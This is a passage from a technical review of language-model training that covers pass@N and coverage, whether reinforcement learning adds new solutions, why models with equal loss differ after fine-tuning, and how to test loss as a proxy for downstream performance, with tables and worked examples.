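| Threading | Earlier checkpoint | 37.1% | 88.6% |
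| Threading | Final checkpoint | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| Mug cleanup | Earlier checkpoint | 55.8% | 91.4% |
| Mug cleanup | Final checkpoint | 50.2% | 86.6% |

The likely reason is that the earlier checkpoint's successes came from a wider range of starting positions. The earlier checkpoint was also the better one to train further, both with reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning on a fixed set of new demonstrations. Sun and colleagues warn that pass@N doesn't rank all checkpoints. When they included much earlier ones with lower pass@1, the best choice depended on the task and the amount of further training.

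Ordinary overfitting probably caused some of the lost coverage. Each single-task policy had only 200 demonstrations, and part of the held-out loss rose late in training while the training loss kept falling. But in the graph experiment, coverage got worse even though the examples were always new.

Repeating runs on a real robot is expensive, so the team also developed a way to choose a checkpoint using only held-out demonstrations. The policy proposes many actions for each recorded situation, and the team measures how far each one is from the demonstrated action. The errors of the closest proposals indicate coverage, and those of the farthest indicate reliability. The team scores each checkpoint on both and picks the one whose weaker score is best. For a real robot arm pushing a T-shaped block, this method selected the checkpoint from epoch 46 of 200. That checkpoint beat the final one by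 10% on pass@1 and 20% on pass@5, though the test used only 20 starting positions.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, the starting model's coverage limits what it can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this was true of the methods then in use. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a few tries, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. In one run that started from Qwen2.5-7B, the scores on held-out competition problems were:

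| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Given many tries, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses could inflate such counts, so the team read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest solved problems in a set of school mathematics. The starting model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems.

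The training clearly worked for a user who asks once, since pass@1 nearly tripled. Yue and colleagues instead study which problems a model can solve at all within a realistic number of tries. Some of the replies test this on other tasks, while others are about success in one or a few tries.

Pass@256 declines because making one approach more likely makes others less likely. Suppose one approach solves 80% of problems, another solves the remaining 20%, and the starting model uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. If training raises the first approach's share to 99%, pass@1 rises to 79% but pass@10 falls to 82%. In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves that when each approach solves some problems that no other approach solves, any gain in pass@1 makes at least one problem less likely to be solved. If one approach is at least as good as the others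 on every problem, the model can shift to it without this tradeoff. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen what a model can solve, but the proof assumes a fixed list of approaches, which excludes the possibility of learning new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the decline to problems that the starting model rarely solves, which are the ones where many tries help most.

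The strongest counterexamples come from tasks that the starting model can hardly do. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the problems in one family of programming puzzles within 128 tries. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all of them. *AuXSpec* (2026), on writing formal specifications for programs, reports a pass@256 of 85.7% before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after it. The starting model solved only one of the 11 problems that the trained model failed to solve. But the gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 tries to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might still catch up with many more tries.

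Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reproduced both results in one setting. They pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems were slightly beyond the pretraining range, at 11 to 14 operations. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too hard. An answer counted as right only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the gains. The researchers suggest that the skeptics tested mathematics and programming tasks that pretraining had already covered well.

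A model may reach a new solution by combining skills it already has. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that had first learned the component skills and were then trained further still outperformed their starting versions at 512 tries. When the starting model had instead memorized the combined task, it caught up with its further-trained version within 32 tries. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues on similar grounds that further training may enable a model to complete a task it never completed before. Pass@N and the coverage profile are both computed from whole answers, so they would underrate such a model.

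Learning from a teacher can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. Over three rounds, Cai and colleagues showed models a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of their abilities, then applied reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 in mathematics rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone. This is consistent with the original skeptical result from Yue and colleagues, who also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raises the whole pass@k curve.

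Model size and the number of tries also matter. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the starting model overtook the trained one on competition mathematics at 7 billion parameters but not at 32 billion. The paper also reports that pass@N is sensitive to the sampling settings. In *KARL* (2026), an agent for knowledge tasks did better with two tries after training than its starting model did with sixteen. That is a large practical gain, but sixteen tries are far fewer than the hundreds at which many of the earlier curves crossed.

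*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 publicly released models with their starting points to measure how much of the improvement in pass@1 comes from new solutions. When answers had to fit within 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing in time. When the starting model had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from answering correctly more often. Problems that only the trained model solved, minus those that only the starting model solved, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved in eight tries, and only 3.5% of these apparent gains were confirmed. All 20 starting models already reasoned at length before outcome RL, so the result may not apply to a plain pretrained model.

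Pass@N is useful for choosing a checkpoint to train further, whichever side is right. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in pretraining and found that those with higher pass@N beforehand generally had higher pass@N afterward. On school mathematics, reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly increased the frequency of solutions the model could already produce.

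## Models with equal loss that differ after further training

A developer who plans to train a model further cares less about its present score than about its score afterward. Suppose two checkpoints have the same loss and both score 60% on a test, and the same fine-tuning then takes one of them to 65% and the other to 72%. The second checkpoint had more *headroom*, meaning that it could still gain more from post-training, but neither its loss nor its score revealed this. (Headroom isn't everything. A checkpoint that climbs from 40% to 62% gains the most and still finishes last.)

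Chen and colleagues argue that differences in coverage are one reason models with equal loss differ after further training. Other researchers have traced such differences to the shape of the loss around a model's parameters, to the length of pretraining and to a single optimizer setting.

### Flat and sharp minima

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023) was an early demonstration that language models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently on downstream tasks. It describes three ways to produce such models: keep training after the loss has stopped falling, use a larger model, or change the training algorithm. The flatness of the loss surface correlated with the differences in performance, which pretraining loss couldn't explain.

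Imagine the loss as a landscape, with a position for every setting of the parameters and a height equal to the loss there. Training ends at a low point, which may lie in a wide basin or a narrow ravine. Two such points can be equally low, but further training moves the parameters, and in a ravine even a small move can raise the loss a lot. At a minimum, shifting every parameter by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ raises the loss on average by about

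$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures along each parameter. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the loss rises by 0.05 nats for a model with a trace of 1,000 and by 1 nat for a model with a trace of 20,000.

Among models with equal pretraining loss, a smaller trace correlated with better downstream performance. The paper also proves that the noise from training on small random batches moves a language model toward flatter minima, which would explain why training can keep helping after the loss stops falling. For an artificial language, the paper proves that the flattest model with minimal loss transfers to downstream tasks.

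The trace is an awkward measure, though, because it depends on how a model's weights are scaled. For example, if a model multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, and has the loss $(ab-1)^2$, then the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical predictions and zero loss. But the trace is $2a^2 + 2b^2$, which is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second. The formula above is also only a rough guide to the damage from fine-tuning, because the weights move in directions that depend on the new data rather than at random.

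### When longer pretraining hurts

Over-training a small model lowers its loss, but in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer and colleagues reported that it can also make the model perform worse after fine-tuning. They compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token model scored more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They argue that a model's parameters become steadily more sensitive to change during pretraining, so the same fine-tuning does more damage.

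*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found a milder version of the effect by fine-tuning checkpoints from different points in pretraining on the same set of conversations. With more pretraining, loss fell on held-out conversations from that set but leveled off or rose slightly on conversations from another source. The later checkpoints were about as good as the final one as chatbots, with win rates near 50% against it, so the extra pretraining neither harmed them nor helped much. Their behavior also depended more on which conversations were used for fine-tuning.

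If growing sensitivity is the problem, pretraining that favors flat regions of the loss landscape should help. It can do this explicitly, by penalizing sharpness, or as a side effect of large learning rates. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (including Springer) tested such choices across model sizes, amounts of data and datasets, and found that they reduced how much a model forgot during later training. Developers usually choose optimizer settings by comparing pretraining losses, which don't reflect this benefit.

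### Weight decay

One such setting is *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Each step subtracts $\gamma\lambda$ times the parameter's value, in addition to the usual update, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the common default of $\lambda = 0.1$, this removes 0.01% of every parameter per step.

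For *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, researchers pretrained five groups of models that differed within each group only in weight decay. They then fine-tuned the models on six sets of reasoning problems, from mathematics to medicine, and compared the weight decay that gave the lowest validation loss with the one that gave the best results after fine-tuning:

| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
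|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the model with the lowest loss was not the best one to fine-tune. The last row matters most in practice, because developers now commonly train small models for that long. In that row, the default weight decay gave the lowest loss, but a model with higher loss learned the tasks better. More weight decay than the default also helped on commonsense tasks and a safety task. The team tried only a handful of values, so the best values for loss and for fine-tuning could be closer together or further apart than they appear in the table. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the same weight decay was best for both.

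The models in each group had the same data and architecture, and under those conditions equal loss usually means equal skill. The evidence for that rule comes mostly from models that had not been fine-tuned. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, for instance, found that optimizer settings hardly changed the relation between a model's loss on ordinary text and its loss on test answers. An optimizer setting could leave that relation unchanged and still affect how readily the model learns something new. The weight-decay experiments offer some clues to the mechanism. With more decay, the models overfitted their pretraining data less, and a linear classifier could more easily separate categories in their internal activations.

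### Choosing among models of one size

Perplexity did even worse in a direct test by Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), reported in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* They trained 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion more tokens each, changing the mix of data, the filtering or the training objective. After fine-tuning all 50, they checked whether the variant with lower perplexity also performed better in each of the 1,225 possible pairs, a test in which random guessing would be right half the time.

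| Predictor | Commonsense reasoning | Answering from retrieved documents | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on hidden spans of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot score on the retrieval tasks | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Perplexity was wrong two times in three, so it still carried information, and a developer who always picked the variant with the worse perplexity would have done fairly well. The training objectives probably explain much of the error. Some variants were trained to predict the next token, while others were trained to fill in spans removed from a text. Ordinary perplexity measures next-token prediction, so it favors the variants trained on it, whether or not they fine-tune well. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that share both an objective and a dataset, where loss is a more reliable measure.

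Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine five predictors, and it picked the better variant in 73% to 75% of pairs it had not seen. It was most reliable when the two variants ended up far apart in performance and much less reliable when they ended up close together, though a wrong choice makes less difference in those cases.

### Good scores before reinforcement learning

For reasoning models, supervised fine-tuning often serves only to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. One team may do the fine-tuning and hand its highest-scoring checkpoint to another team. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) used more than a million GPU-hours to test whether that checkpoint is the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

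Models that scored higher after fine-tuning often did not score higher after reinforcement learning. Eight passes over the same worked solutions took four times the compute of two passes and gave a better score before reinforcement learning, but a worse one after it. Fine-tuning on the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly, but the final model was worse than one fine-tuned on a random selection. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B improved the model substantially before reinforcement learning, but left the final score unchanged or lower.

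The team looked for something that would predict the final score better. For two other models, they correlated each candidate's predicted ranking with the actual ranking after reinforcement learning. In one set of experiments, the fine-tuning examples came from a single source and only their number and repetition varied. In the other, the team varied which examples it selected:

| Predictor, measured before reinforcement learning | Varying repetition: Llama3-8B | Varying repetition: Mistral-Nemo-12B | Varying selection: Llama3-8B | Varying selection: Mistral-Nemo-12B |
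|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

In this case, held-out loss predicts the benefit of reinforcement learning better than the benchmark score does. With repeated passes over the same examples, the model's pass@1 kept improving while its held-out loss rose, and the higher that loss, the less reinforcement learning added. Kopiczko and colleagues had success with many passes despite a rising validation loss, but this is consistent because they scored the fine-tuned model itself. A developer can ignore the rising loss if training ends with fine-tuning, but probably not if reinforcement learning follows.

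The held-out loss has no entries in the last two columns because each selection of examples follows its own distribution, so the models share no common text on which to compare them fairly. Pass@64 works in both settings, but it requires at least 64 long answers per question. All the tests were in mathematics and used GRPO for reinforcement learning.

Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give a reason why a good score can go with little room to improve. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and GRPO samples $g$ answers, each scored 0 or 1, the expected variance of the rewards within the group is

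$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

GRPO learns from differences in reward among a model's answers to the same problem. A model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest both have a pass@1 of 50%. With groups of eight answers, the reward variance on each problem averages 0.22 for the first model and is zero for the second, so GRPO can't improve the second. Too much fine-tuning makes a model more like the second one, repeating the same few answers. As Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for longer, up to 5.8 passes, its best pass@10 during later reinforcement learning fell from 0.806 to 0.481. The checkpoints that scored highest before reinforcement learning tended to do worst during it.

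Changing the fine-tuning loss may help. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* proposes giving less weight to steps in an example solution that the model would be unlikely to take, since it will rarely take them during reinforcement learning. Models fine-tuned this way did better on logic puzzles and mathematics after reinforcement learning.

Some differences go back to pretraining and don't show up in the fine-tuned scores. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, split one partly pretrained checkpoint into six branches and finished pretraining each on a different 500 million tokens, at most 1% as much text as the checkpoint had already been trained on. After identical fine-tuning, the branches were within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general capability. But they ended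 up far apart after identical further training, both when it used comparisons between answers and when it used automatically checked rewards.

### Sudden changes in generalization

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved checkpoints of two public model families, OLMo3 and Apertus, and found some abrupt reversals, although developers usually assume that a model matures steadily while its loss falls. In one test, the prompt lists simple arithmetic problems whose answers go up by one each time (8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 192 − 189 = 3), followed by 68 − 60. A model that follows the pattern answers 4 instead of the correct 8. Although its loss looked steady throughout, OLMo3-32B got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

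Other tests gave similar results. In one, the examples in the prompt label positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive, and the model must adopt the reversed labels. In another, the model reads roughly a hundred facts about an unnamed historical figure. From 2 trillion training tokens onward, OLMo3-32B could name one such figure about 90% of the time. But on questions that needed a further step, such as naming that person's doctor, its accuracy swung between 20% and 95% from one saved checkpoint to the next. Smaller models' accuracy varied less on some tests, mostly because they kept giving the shallow answer.

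The team checked several ordinary explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation is always this noisy | Ran the checkpoints on ten common datasets | Scores were stable |
| Right-or-wrong scoring exaggerates small changes | Compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers | The swings remained |
| Each training step throws the model back and forth | Trained for one more step, even at a high learning rate | The answers' probabilities hardly moved |
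| The parameters fluctuate around a good average | Averaged the parameters of five checkpoints | The swings got smaller but didn't go away |
| The models had too little training | Used models with 9 to 90 times the compute-optimal amount of data | The swings persisted |

The one-step test rules out jitter between neighboring updates, but not a slower drift over the many updates in 20 billion tokens, which is how the team explains the differences. They suggest that mechanisms that generalize compete with shallow ones for a model's limited capacity from early in training, and that the text in each stretch of pretraining determines which kind prevails. In a small follow-up, they continued training OLMo3-32B on text selected for its apparent effect on the arithmetic test. One selection kept the model doing arithmetic and another kept it following the pattern, while on random text it kept switching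 between the two. This fits the explanation, but it is one test on one model.

These swings can affect later training. The team picked two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on most of the team's tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did badly. They fine-tuned both on mathematics, then tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%. After general fine-tuning with a little safety data, the earlier checkpoint also resisted 53% of attacks in which someone writes the start of a harmful reply for the model to continue, against 21% for the later one. The earlier checkpoint generalized better than the final checkpoint of pretraining too, although further pretraining helped on tasks like those in the fine-tuning data.

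Since the team chose the two checkpoints for their contrast, a typical pair would probably differ less. A checkpoint that generalizes well on one dataset may also generalize poorly on another. On the test with reversed labels, checkpoints' results on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43, and their results on film reviews and topic labels were almost uncorrelated. A developer would therefore want several such tests, including some close to the intended use.

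Wen and colleagues tried to predict the swings among the same checkpoints from seven measures of model complexity, some related to sharpness. For each measure, they used the layer of the network that correlated best with performance, and the average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56. A random measure, given the same choice of layers, reached 0.4. A single complexity measure often correlated positively in one layer and negatively in another. These findings make flatness look like a poor general gauge of whether a checkpoint will generalize, but they don't refute the 2023 results, which concerned a different measure and performance on downstream tasks.

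### Measuring headroom during a pretraining run

If no property of a checkpoint reliably predicts its response to further training, the developer can train it briefly and measure the result. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Second Run*, did this while pretraining 801-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The run used 11.8 trillion tokens and took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. It was too expensive to repeat, so the team had to judge its progress from the checkpoints alone.

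They fine-tuned 23 of them on the same 6.33 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instruction following, with one or two passes over the data. Twice during pretraining, the checkpoints' ordinary benchmark scores seemed to have stopped improving while the scores after fine-tuning continued to rise:

| Stretch of pretraining | Average score before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
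|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 7 trillion tokens | 60.96 to 60.76 | 65.34 to 66.83 |
| 8.1 to 11.5 trillion tokens | 64.59 to 65.21 | 70.54 to 72.93 |

A developer who looked only at the middle column might have stopped the run or changed a recipe that was working. But the two columns come from different sets of benchmarks, so part of the contrast may be due to the tests and not the fine-tuning. Both columns also contain only benchmark scores, so they don't show whether the pretraining loss would have given the same false alarm.

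Fine-tuning also changed the order of the checkpoints. The rank correlation between scores before and after was 0.80 among 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 among ten later ones. Ranking the checkpoints by how long they had trained requires no fine-tuning and would have predicted the fine-tuned scores better, with a correlation of about 0.96 in both groups. In this run, the latest checkpoint was nearly always the best, unlike in the experiments by Springer and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues. So the team mainly learned from the brief fine-tuning that more pretraining was still worthwhile, which is useful to know halfway through.

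Fine-tuning took about 228 billion tokens, only 2% of what pretraining used, not counting testing. This included two passes for the 13 earlier checkpoints and one for the rest. The team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so small differences between neighbors may be chance. A more basic limitation is that the scores were measured after supervised fine-tuning, and Kang and colleagues found such scores to be an unreliable guide to results after reinforcement learning. Measuring pass@64 on the same fine-tuned checkpoints would address this but require some extra compute.

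A second measure, which the team calls *learning aptitude*, follows the score as fine-tuning goes on. For most models it rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of data:

$$s(N) = b + k\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

Here $N$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, $N_0$ is the amount at the first measurement, $b$ is the score at that point and $k$ is the gain from ten times as much data. Suppose model A has $b = 40$ and $k = 3$, and model B has $b = 31$ and $k = 9$. B starts nine points behind and catches up at about 32 times the initial data, where both score 44.5. To reach 49, A needs 1,000 times the initial data and B only 100 times. Scores can't exceed 100, so the linear trend must eventually end, and such forecasts are safest close to the measured range.

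The team used these curves to compare 801-30B with Qwen3-30B, a model of the same size and architecture. On a test of calling software functions, 801-30B started at 31.3 and Qwen3-30B at 40.0, but 801-30B gained 8.6 points per tenfold increase in data, while Qwen3-30B gained 3.3. By the end of fine-tuning, 801-30B led by 48.7 to 46.3. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks, 801-30B led from the start and finished at 43.4, compared with 8.8 for Qwen3-30B. That lead is weaker evidence of general aptitude because 801-30B's pretraining had included more than 100 billion tokens of AI agents working on real software projects. The team hasn't yet used learning curves to choose between checkpoints of a single run.

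The third measure addresses the possibility that a pretrained model has a skill but fails to show it in a given test format. The team tested each checkpoint in every available format, such as with and without worked examples in the prompt, and kept the best score on each benchmark. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the format that gave the best score changed during pretraining, so scores from a single format could have dropped without any loss of skill. Keeping the best score introduces an upward bias, since the highest of three equally noisy scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. This matters little when every checkpoint is tested in the same formats, but it would favor a model tested in more of them.

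Fine-tuning several models on the same data also revealed differences that were not visible in their base scores. Before fine-tuning, 801-30B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning averaged 73.13 and 73.07 on 13 benchmarks. Afterward, 801-30B led 81.3 to 79.9 on general tests, and 28.7 to 10.5 on five tests of factual knowledge, long documents and learning from context.

### Looking for better models nearby

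*Neural Thickets* (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't involve any training. Add a small random change $\epsilon$ to all of a model's weights and test the result on a task. The *solution density* is the probability that the change improves the score by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = P_{\epsilon}\big[\,\text{score}(\theta+\epsilon) \ge \text{score}(\theta) + m\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and the random changes have a scale of 0.001. Flatness describes the average effect of such a change on the loss, while solution density depends on the rare changes that help with a task, much as pass@N depends on rare correct answers. If 3 random changes in 1,000 improve the score enough, then 1,000 tries have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At a tenth of that density, the chance is 26%.

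Solution density rose steadily with model size, for several choices of the margin. The improvements found around larger models were also more varied, with different changes helping on different tasks. If good solutions lie close by in many directions, further training should find one more easily, which may be part of why large models fine-tune well. But larger models usually have lower loss too, so a harder test would be whether solution density predicts which of several models with equal loss gains more from fine-tuning. Solution density is also somewhat noisy, because with a limited number of test questions some random changes will raise the score by luck.

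Developers who have already post-trained a model can use the results to help predict which individual problems a new round of reinforcement learning will improve. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), the gains from one post-trained version of a base model predicted those of another, independently trained version better than any signal from the base model alone. This held for both base models studied, with typical correlations of 0.50 and 0.33, and the best-matched pairs reached about 0.7. The method requires a few dozen answers per problem from the base model and from one post-trained version. A new pretraining checkpoint has no such version yet, so its developer would first have to make one, for example by brief fine-tuning.

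## Measuring how well loss tracks the target

How closely loss tracks skill depends on which models are compared. In the experiments so far, the relation has ranged from almost perfect to worse than guessing. A developer can therefore learn little about a particular choice from a correlation measured on someone else's models, but can measure the relation directly on a few models that resemble the candidates.

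### A procedure for checking a proxy

1. State the decision. "Which of these five weight decays should the full-size model use?" is specific enough to test, and "Is loss a good measure?" is not.
2. Collect models that differ in the way the options differ. For a choice of weight decay, the models should differ in weight decay. Checkpoints from a single run won't do, because loss and skill both improve as training goes on.
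3. Measure the loss and the target on every model, using the same held-out text and the same test. If post-training will follow, the target is the score after post-training, or after brief fine-tuning as a cheaper substitute.
4. Report how often loss picks the better of two models, how much its wrong choices cost, and how uncertain both numbers are.

A developer who tries several validation texts and keeps the one that best matches the test scores is selecting partly for chance agreement. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They looked for the best way to train on only 200 million tokens, chose their recipes by validation loss alone, and ran benchmarks only afterwards. The models with lower loss made fewer errors on average across three benchmarks. This was a fairly easy test, because the losses of some models differed by nearly 0.4 nats.

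### Ranking accuracy and the cost of a wrong choice

Suppose a developer has trained five candidates:

| Model | Loss (nats) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.60 | 41 |
| B | 2.62 | 44 |
| C | 2.65 | 43 |
| D | 2.70 | 38 |
| E | 2.80 | 33 |

Five models make ten pairs. In eight of them the model with the lower loss also has the higher score, so the *ranking accuracy* is 80%, where guessing would give 50%. The exceptions are A against B and A against C. *Kendall's tau* expresses the same result on a scale from −1 to 1:

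$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}} = \frac{8-2}{10} = 0.6$$

The ordinary correlation between loss and score is −0.91, which looks even better. Yet a developer who picks the model with the lowest loss will choose model A, which scores 3 points below model B. Ranking accuracy doesn't reflect the size of this gap, because it counts every wrong pair equally. If A had scored 42.9, loss would still have ordered eight pairs correctly, but A would have been only 1.1 points below B.

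Five models are also not much evidence. If loss had nothing to do with score, all 120 possible orders of the models would be equally likely. Fourteen of those orders put at least eight of the ten pairs in the right order, so loss would do this well by chance 12% of the time. Each model appears in four pairs, so the pairs are not separate tests, and one unlucky score can put several of them in the wrong order.

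### Narrow ranges and noisy tests

If the developer had trained only A, B and C, loss would have ordered only one of the three pairs correctly, and the correlation would have been +0.56, which would suggest that a higher loss is better. These three losses lie within 0.05 nats of each other, so other influences on the score can easily outweigh the differences in loss. Adding a very bad model makes the correlation look strong, even though nobody would have chosen that model. The range of losses in the check should therefore match the range among the serious candidates.

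A small test can also hide a relation. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 42%, the standard error is 2.2 points on OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions, and 0.4 points on MMLU, which has 14,042. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.4 times as large, or 3.1 and 0.6 points. (It is somewhat smaller in practice, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong.) A's deficit of 3 points on a 500-question test could therefore easily be due to chance. If two models truly differ by one point, a 500-question test ranks them in the wrong order 37% of the time, so even a proxy that always ranked them correctly would seem to fail on more than a third of such pairs. With a test the size of MMLU, the order is wrong 4% of the time.

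Both problems affect the eight small models in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Their losses ranged from 3.792 to 4.000 and their mean scores from 41.0% to 43.3%. Ranking the models by loss put 19 of the 28 pairs in the right order and seven in the wrong order, and the other two pairs had tied scores. Without the baseline, which came last on both measures, only 12 of 21 pairs were in the right order. But choosing the model with the lowest loss would have given the second-best score, just 0.4 points below the best.

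That ranking depends heavily on COPA, one of the five benchmarks in the mean, which has only 100 questions. Scores on it ranged from 50% to 60%, enough to move the mean by two points. Without COPA, a different model comes first. The experiment therefore can't show whether the wrong pairs are due to a weakness in the loss or in the benchmarks.

### Plotting score against loss

Lourie and colleagues used a plot to check that pre-norm and post-norm transformers fell on one curve before comparing the two designs by loss. Each point is a model, colored by design, with loss on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis. If both colors fall along one curve, models with equal loss have about equal scores regardless of design, so loss can stand in for score in that comparison.

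The curve doesn't have to be straight, or even rise steadily as loss falls. Lourie and colleagues made a similar plot for models with randomly varied architectures trained on the same text. Models with equal loss had similar scores even on tasks where the curve was irregular.

If the colors form two curves, loss can still be useful if it is corrected for the design. Suppose that near a loss of 2.65, every 0.01-nat reduction in loss adds one point to the score, but design B scores 3 points less than design A at the same loss. A developer should then prefer B only if its loss is more than 0.03 nats lower than A's.

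The plot can mislead if the designs' losses don't overlap, because the designs then can't be compared at the same loss. Noise can also hide a gap of a point or two between the curves, so a developer should work out how large a gap the test could have missed.

### Loss on the correct answer alone

General validation loss includes many predictions that have little to do with the task. A *task loss* counts only the correct answer, not the words of the question or the wrong options. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the negative log-probability the model assigns to the correct answer given the question, divided by the answer's length in bytes.

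Leaving out the wrong options is a weakness, since they help determine whether the model picks the right one. Bhagia and colleagues therefore also tried a cross-entropy over all the options. If option $k$ has a loss per byte of $L_k$, and the correct option's is $L_c$, it is

$$\ln \sum_k e^{-(L_k - L_c)}$$

The large models' actual values of this cross-entropy predicted accuracy slightly better than task loss did, but they were harder to forecast from small models. Losses per byte differ little between options, so the cross-entropy hardly changes as a model improves. On PIQA, a test of everyday physics with two options per question, a model with no preference has a cross-entropy of 0.693. If a model's loss per byte is 0.08 lower on the right option than on the wrong one, the cross-entropy is still 0.654. Models at chance had a value of about 0.69 and a model with 83% accuracy had 0.65, so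 a small error in forecasting the cross-entropy becomes a large error in predicted accuracy.

### Predicting accuracy in two steps

Bhagia and colleagues mainly used task loss to forecast the accuracy of large models. Like Gadre and colleagues, they work in two steps. The usual scaling law, fitted separately for each task, predicts the task loss $L$ from the number of parameters and training tokens. An S-shaped curve then converts the task loss into accuracy:

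$$\mathrm{Acc}(L) = b - \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}$$

The other letters are constants, also fitted for each task. The curve stays near chance when the loss is high and approaches 100% as the loss falls. For MMLU, the fitted curve gives an accuracy of 36% at a task loss of 1.0, 48% at 0.8 and 65% at 0.6.

The team fitted the formulas to 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then forecast two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion. Training the small models took less than 1% as much compute as training the two large ones. The team also made forecasts with the general loss on C4 web text in place of task loss. The table gives the errors in percentage points of accuracy:

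| Task | Task loss, 7B | Task loss, 13B | C4 loss, 7B | C4 loss, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
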